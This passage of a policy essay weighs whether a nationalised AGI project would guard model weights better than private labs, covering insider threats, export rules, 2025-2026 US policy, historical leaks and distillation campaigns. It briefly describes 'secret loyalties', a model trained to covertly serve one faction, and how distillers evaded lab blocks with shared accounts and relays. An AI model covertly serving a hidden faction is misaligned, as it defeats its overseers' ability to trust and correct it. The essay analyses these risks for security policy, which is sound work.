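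Aschenbrenner wants to go further, with security clearances, regular integrity tests, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave. Gladstone AI, a consultancy that has advised the US government, argued in *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) that Beijing can pressure Chinese citizens at American labs through their families in China. That risk is real even with honest employees, who can still give in to a threat against a parent.

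But a citizens-only rule would exclude a large share of the workforce. About 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the US were born or educated abroad, according to a July 2023 estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Of the researchers who published at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading AI conferences, 38 percent took their first degree in China, up from 29 percent five years earlier. Both figures include US citizens, since many immigrants naturalise and some Americans study abroad. The share that the rule would exclude is therefore smaller than 70 percent, but nobody outside the labs knows by how much because the labs don't publish their own numbers.

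Just Security's main objection to excluding these researchers is that China is the most likely alternative employer for many of them and already actively recruits them. An excluded researcher takes years of algorithmic secrets with them, so a lab could lose more this way than it would have lost to the spies it kept out.

A lab that imposed such a rule on its own would also risk breaking the law. The Immigration and Nationality Act bars most employers from rejecting refugees, people with asylum and many permanent residents because they are not citizens, though it doesn't give workers on temporary visas the same protection. The Civil Rights Act bars discrimination by national origin. Both laws have exceptions for certain federal security requirements, so the government could make such a restriction lawful through a contract or an order, without running the lab.

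Export control offers a less drastic model. Showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the US already counts as exporting it to that person's country. Defence and chip companies therefore use technology control plans, which set out who may see what and how access is recorded. One provision of the arms-export rules lets firms screen staff for "substantive contacts" with certain countries, such as regular travel or business ties, instead of excluding them by nationality. Just Security recommends this screening for labs, with the deepest checks for the few people who could move weights. It is meant to detect conduct such as Ding's travel to China and his approaches to investors there. The arms-export rules also have a policy of denying licences for Chinese citizens, so labs may still have to keep them off some weapons-related tests.

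### What Washington has done

The boldest proposal came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which recommended in November 2024 that Congress set up a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. The recommendation was not binding. It dealt mostly with contracts and funding for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and set no security standard for model weights.

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told agencies to work with AI developers against hackers and insider threats. It also called for security standards for data centres that serve the military and intelligence agencies. Because the plan was only a policy document, it placed no duty on labs and supplied no money.

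Congress has acted mainly through military procurement. Gekker and colleagues point to section 1627 of the fiscal year 2026 defence bill, which proposed requirements on insider threats, supply chains and staff for companies that sell AI to the Pentagon. A version became law in December 2025 and directs the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it acquires. The law is the closest thing to a federal requirement to protect weights, but a lab can avoid it by not selling to the military.

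Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), names protection against theft as a goal. Its main provision on frontier models is a voluntary framework under which labs can give the government access up to 30 days before they release a model to other trusted partners. The order rules out mandatory licensing and neither requires nor funds the protection of weights. The administration had still not published the framework by mid-October (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). The NSA has a leading role in testing the models, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026), but the tests measure what the models can do, which reveals little about whether a spy could steal them.

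A few days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum that offers labs most of the powers on Aschenbrenner's list. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the intelligence agencies and the NSA 120 days to form partnerships with "willing" companies. The help may include threat intelligence, joint attack exercises, personnel vetting, physical and cyber security for data centres, and research that companies can't do alone. The memorandum compares the technical support to what defence contractors get. It's the clearest official sign that the US government thinks it can lend these powers to private labs. But companies can decline, agencies can choose what to offer, and the help depends on money that Congress has yet to assign. The memorandum also doesn't require agencies to publish their agreements, so outsiders may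 not learn how much help a lab has received.

A bipartisan Senate bill from October would have the Pentagon write reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors, according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026). The bill is still a proposal, like the broader AI bills pending in December 2026. Trump's "AI Force", which he announced on social media in September as a counterpart to the Space Force, is even vaguer. *Trump wants a new AI czar and an "AI Force"* (Pantazi, 2026) reported that he gave few details of its task, budget or place in government.

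### Partnerships and their price

Gekker and colleagues drew their agenda from more than 20 experts. In their summary table, a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage ranks first in importance and public-private partnerships on AI security rank sixth, though the chapter on the national strategy ranks it tenth. Only 14 people took part in the scoring workshop, so the exact order matters little.

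Deterrence means threatening sanctions or diplomatic penalties against a state that steals model weights. The US can usually identify who carried out a major cyberattack, but proving it publicly is harder. No office in Washington is currently responsible for extending US deterrence policy to AI. A government project would need such a policy as much as private labs do.

They suggest partnerships in which AI labs use secure computing sites at the Energy Department's national laboratories, which already guard nuclear secrets, and agencies run attack exercises with tools private testers can't match. The government would share the cost, because a lab that pays for SL5 gets only part of the benefit. It could also set the same minimum security standard for every lab, which would address Aschenbrenner's commons problem. They go too far when they argue that private companies cannot build the necessary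 physical isolation, since Thiergart and colleagues describe how a company could. Their case is stronger on counterintelligence, because no company has the access or legal authority it requires.

Some of the authors have a commercial interest in the recommendations. Three work for Irregular, which sells security testing to labs and governments, and two of those three co-founded it and own shares. They disclose that several recommendations, including partnerships, could expand Irregular's market. A fourth author co-founded Watertight AI, which makes monitoring tools for AI agents. RAND told its peer reviewers about these interests and asked them to look for bias. The interests are a reason for caution about the calls for more outside testing, but less so about deterrence, which would earn Irregular nothing directly.

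"Partnership" can also mean very different things. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, proposes a national programme to develop the missing hardware, software, personnel and facility security, which labs could then use while staying in charge of their models. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that the US and its allies carry out the largest training runs jointly with companies at a few heavily guarded sites, which is close to a government project shared by several governments.

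Even the milder kind of help could come with conditions. In the memorandum that offers assistance, Trump also ordered agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, or materially modify it without the government's approval. Agencies must, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. These terms apply to AI that the government uses, so a lab could in principle accept security help without selling to the military. But that may be difficult, because companies usually get clearances through classified contracts.

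Refusing the government's help would not keep it out of the labs either. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, including foreigners inside the US. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and cut off its own foreign employees. The department lifted the controls on 30 June after two weeks of negotiation. It had imposed them under ordinary export law, which required neither a stake in the company nor a security partnership with it.

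## Would a government project leak less, and is the secrecy worth having?

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, had most of the powers that Aschenbrenner wants a government AI project to have. The army ran it, investigators vetted the staff, and censors read the mail at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the weapons, but Soviet intelligence still had sources there. In June 1945, weeks before the first test, the physicist Klaus Fuchs handed over a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old physicist, had already passed on information about the same design, so Moscow could check the two accounts against each other. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, was nearly a copy of that design. Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union a year or two.

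Fuchs and Hall both acted mainly out of conviction, which is hard to detect in a background check. The project also had to let its scientists talk to each other. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, wanted each person to know only what their job required, but the laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, held open discussions within the laboratory because the design work needed them. However, no spy is known to have penetrated the project for Germany, the enemy it was racing.

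*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) cites the Soviet leaks as evidence that perfect security is impossible. That is true, but Aschenbrenner only needs a government project to leak much less than a well-defended private lab would.

Later breaches are closer to the theft a lab would face. In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management, which handled most federal background checks, disclosed that hackers had taken records on about 22 million people. American officials blamed China. The files included applicants' clearance forms, which would help an intelligence service decide whom to blackmail. A project that put every AI researcher through this vetting would create more such files. But the office was a civilian personnel agency with old computer systems, so its failure is weak evidence of how well a guarded weapons laboratory would protect its secrets.

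The intelligence agencies have lost secrets too. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools taken from the NSA, and North Korean hackers built one of them into WannaCry, the malicious software that disrupted British hospitals in 2017. The public still doesn't know how the group got the tools. In March 2017 WikiLeaks began publishing the CIA's tools, and a court later sentenced Joshua Schulte, a former CIA programmer, to 40 years in prison, mostly for that leak. Schulte had a clearance and knew the penalties. The CIA's internal review found that staff shared administrator passwords and that the agency didn't notice the theft until WikiLeaks published the tools about a year later. The reviewers wrote that if the thief had given the tools to a foreign state instead, "we might still be unaware of the loss".

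These cases show that state control isn't sufficient, but they don't show how often it fails. The public rarely hears about secrets that are kept, and some leaks take decades to become public. Historians publicly identified another Soviet spy at Los Alamos, Oscar Seborer, only in 2019. Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, invented public-key cryptography in the early 1970s and kept it secret until 1997. The known thefts from AI companies are just as unrepresentative, so nobody can tell from the two records which kind of institution leaks less.

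### One rich target or several poorer ones

Merging the labs would leave fewer systems to defend and more money to defend each one, but it would also put everything worth stealing in one organisation. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note that its authors call rough, concludes that a single project's model weights would be harder to steal but that China would try harder, and perhaps earlier, to steal them. Forethought doesn't know which effect is larger.

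Whether a single project would leak less depends on its own risk of theft and on how well separate labs could be secured without it. Suppose four labs each have a 20 percent chance of losing their best model to China, and the risks are independent. The chance that at least one lab loses its model is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59 percent, so a single project would be safer unless being a more valuable target raised its own risk above that. But if the government helped each lab cut its risk to 5 percent, the combined risk would fall to about 19 percent, and the project's risk would have to be lower than that. These numbers are invented, and the comparison favors the project because it ignores the fact that a thief who robs one of four labs doesn't get the other three labs' methods.

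Forethought thinks the government could provide or require strong security at several labs, though it admits that it isn't expert in security. It adds that some weaknesses grow with the number of people and buildings rather than the number of organisations, so a big enough project could be more exposed than the labs it replaced. Its most useful point is that stronger security keeps out criminals and weaker states, which have no special reason to try harder against a merged project, while China does have a reason. Centralisation may therefore do more to stop dangerous models spreading than to protect an American lead.

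### Theft, sabotage and war

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a government project would provoke attacks that no security could withstand. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They expect rival states to treat any bid for superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work, as a threat to their survival. A rival would start by spying. It might then bribe insiders to corrupt a training run, hack cooling systems and power plants, and finally bomb the data centres. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A desert compound full of chips would be easy to see by satellite. Building it underground would take three to five times as long as building an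 ordinary data centre and would still leave it open to hackers and insiders.

They consider security against a superpower "implausible" and not worth attempting. They argue that it could take years of extreme effort and would force labs to remove many foreign researchers and move the rest somewhere isolated. They would instead defend against well-funded terrorists and ideological insiders. The claim that researchers would have to move looks overstated now, since the draft SL5 standard lets them work from San Francisco over encrypted lines. Losing foreign researchers is harder to avoid.

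Katzke and Futerman argue that an American project would face a dilemma. If rivals can steal from it, they will keep pace, and if they can't, they may attack it before it finishes. The argument assumes, as supporters of a race usually do, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states understand this. Centralising the work for security would also make it easier to destroy in one strike. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

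The dilemma is not strict, because security can delay a theft without ruling it out, and a rival that expects to catch up in a year has less reason to start a war than one that expects never to catch up. More importantly, the danger comes from the attempt to gain an overwhelming lead. A private lab that came close to superintelligence behind SL5 security would frighten Beijing about as much as a government project would, although state ownership might well cause more alarm by making the effort look more like a weapons programme. The objection is therefore a stronger argument against racing than against nationalisation.

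### Objections on other grounds

Forethought's best guess is that centralisation would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. With no rival Western labs, a small group close to the president could have far better AI than anyone else in the country. The group would be under no pressure to sell its best models, and few outside experts could detect any abuse. Katzke and Futerman fear that such a group could carry out a coup. They add that a project built quickly and in secret would escape the public scrutiny that might prevent one.

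A well-designed project could reduce this danger. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) takes no position on whether such a project should exist, but proposes internal auditors, protected channels for dissent, and a board of technical experts with legal power to block new training runs. Private ownership doesn't guarantee protection either, since one company could pull far ahead of the rest. Forethought replies that a government can repeal its own checks more easily than a company can get rid of its competitors, and that no plan it has seen is robust enough.

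Most of this has nothing to do with foreign spies, and someone could accept all of it and still believe that a project would leak less. The exception is an insider threat that Forethought calls secret loyalties, in which someone might train a model to covertly serve one person or faction. A single project would have fewer independent experts able to find out, and extra secrecy could make the threat worse.

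A government project would speed up the work by pooling all the labs' chips, but bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas would slow it down, and Forethought can't say which effect would be larger. The construction, vetting and restricted networks needed for security would also delay a private lab at SL5, but only nationalisation would add the disruption of merging the companies.

### If the ideas get out anyway

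Many supporters of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, think trying to keep models secret is a waste of effort. In 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta was then publishing its best models, wrote that "stealing models that fit on a thumb drive is relatively easy" and that closing them would mainly disadvantage the US and its allies. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said the same year that in the face of disruptive technology "moats created by closed source are temporary". Both had commercial reasons to say so. A year later Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

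Secrecy can fail without theft, because outsiders can make the same discovery independently. GCHQ kept its work on public-key cryptography secret for more than two decades, but American academics published their own version in 1976, within a few years of GCHQ's discovery. AI researchers change employers often and read the same papers, so they should rediscover one another's methods at least as quickly.

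The strongest recent evidence for this view is Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released for download in July 2026. It scored 158 on an index that combines more than 50 benchmarks, against 163 for Anthropic's Fable 5, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026) by SCSP, a think tank that Schmidt founded. SCSP roughly estimates that the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then widened to 9 by that November. So the gap has been small for a while, but it hasn't closed steadily, and American labs have released stronger models since Fable 5.

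Openness also has practical benefits. Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers three days after the launch for lack of computing power, but *China's Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models* (Krywko, 2026) explains that releasing the weights let other companies run the model on their own machines. The Chinese business site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn) reported in *刚刚Kimi K3开源！* (2026) that Moonshot also published a technical report and some of its training software. Ahmad, the founder of the American start-up OsmanticAI, urged people to download this "local Fable 5" because nobody could then take it away from them. Anthropic had suspended Fable 5 a few weeks earlier because of US export controls.

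Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued for shared research in January 2025, after DeepSeek's success. He wrote that DeepSeek had built on other people's published work and that everyone could now profit from DeepSeek's: "That is the power of open research and open source." A project that classified its methods would give up those gains. It would also lose outside researchers who might find its mistakes.

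The small gap weakens Aschenbrenner's argument by his own estimate. He assumes a threefold gain each year, so the 10- to 100-fold advantage he hopes for would require about two to four years of secrecy. Methods that stay secret for only six months give an advantage of about 1.7-fold. His better reply is that months may come to matter much more. If AI can automate AI research, a lab could make years of progress in those six months, or spend part of them on safety work without falling behind.

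There is a case for keeping dangerous models from criminals whether or not the US beats China. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that publishing the weights of a model able to help build biological weapons could be far worse than losing them to a rival superpower, because nobody can recall a published file and terrorists are more likely to use it. Protecting weights from criminals is also cheaper than protecting them from a state. That protection won't last if another company publishes an equally capable model, but it gives governments time to repair vulnerable infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment. The same reasoning has been applied to Chinese releases. Feng (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans on Chinese open source*, reported a dispute in Silicon Valley over whether the US should ban them.

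### Copying a model by asking it questions

Distillation, the copying of a model through its answers, is a problem for both camps. In a September 2026 advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models. The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' strategy, and they think Beijing likely knew about it. The companies reportedly shared bulk-bought subscriptions among developers and sent requests through "transfer stations", relays that hide where a customer is. When an American lab blocked one route, automated systems switched to another.

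SCSP reports that Anthropic has attributed at least 44.8 million exchanges with Claude to four of the six companies, through about 49,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic tied almost 25,000 of those accounts to Alibaba, and they produced 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks of spring 2026. Nobody outside Anthropic has verified these counts.

The agencies' advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but neither was publicly available before August 2025. The claim that Moonshot used Fable 5 to train Kimi K3 is in dispute. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, quoted a Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, who joked that the company must have trained a frontier model in the 15 days between the two releases. Xian's count leaves out a few days in June when Fable 5 was available before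 its suspension. Two weeks is far too short to train such a model from scratch, but it could be enough to add another model's answers late in training. Other critics told Shen's newspaper or wrote online that a model's output isn't copyrighted, so copying it isn't theft of intellectual property, even if it breaks the seller's terms.

Like an air gap, limits on outgoing data do little to stop distillation, because the lab sends the model's answers out on purpose. Ten billion tokens, at roughly four bytes each, come to 40 gigabytes, well under the 100 gigabytes a year that RAND's suggested SL4 limit would allow for a 2-terabyte model. State ownership doesn't change this if the state sells access to the public. Either a government project or a private lab could refuse to sell access, but that would also withhold the model from legitimate users.

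The agencies recommend watching for suspicious accounts, subtly degrading the answers given to suspected distillers, and sharing information between companies, since a campaign spread over several providers may look harmless to each. Private labs can do all three with government help, though degrading answers could also affect honest customers.

A distilled copy is worth less than stolen weights, which come with all the model's abilities, including any the lab never offered to customers. A distiller needs its own capable model, plus engineers and computing power to train it further, and learns only what the original model's answers reveal. It also can't copy a model that the lab keeps for internal use, which is the kind Aschenbrenner most wants to protect. But the distiller owns the result outright and can publish it without the original lab's safeguards.

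That makes the small gap harder to interpret. If Chinese companies came close to the frontier mainly through distillation, they needed continued access to models whose weights stayed secret, so their success doesn't show that secrets are useless. If they did it mainly through their own engineering, blocking distillation won't restore much of a lead. SCSP acknowledges real Chinese engineering gains and cautions that benchmark scores can't separate the two explanations.
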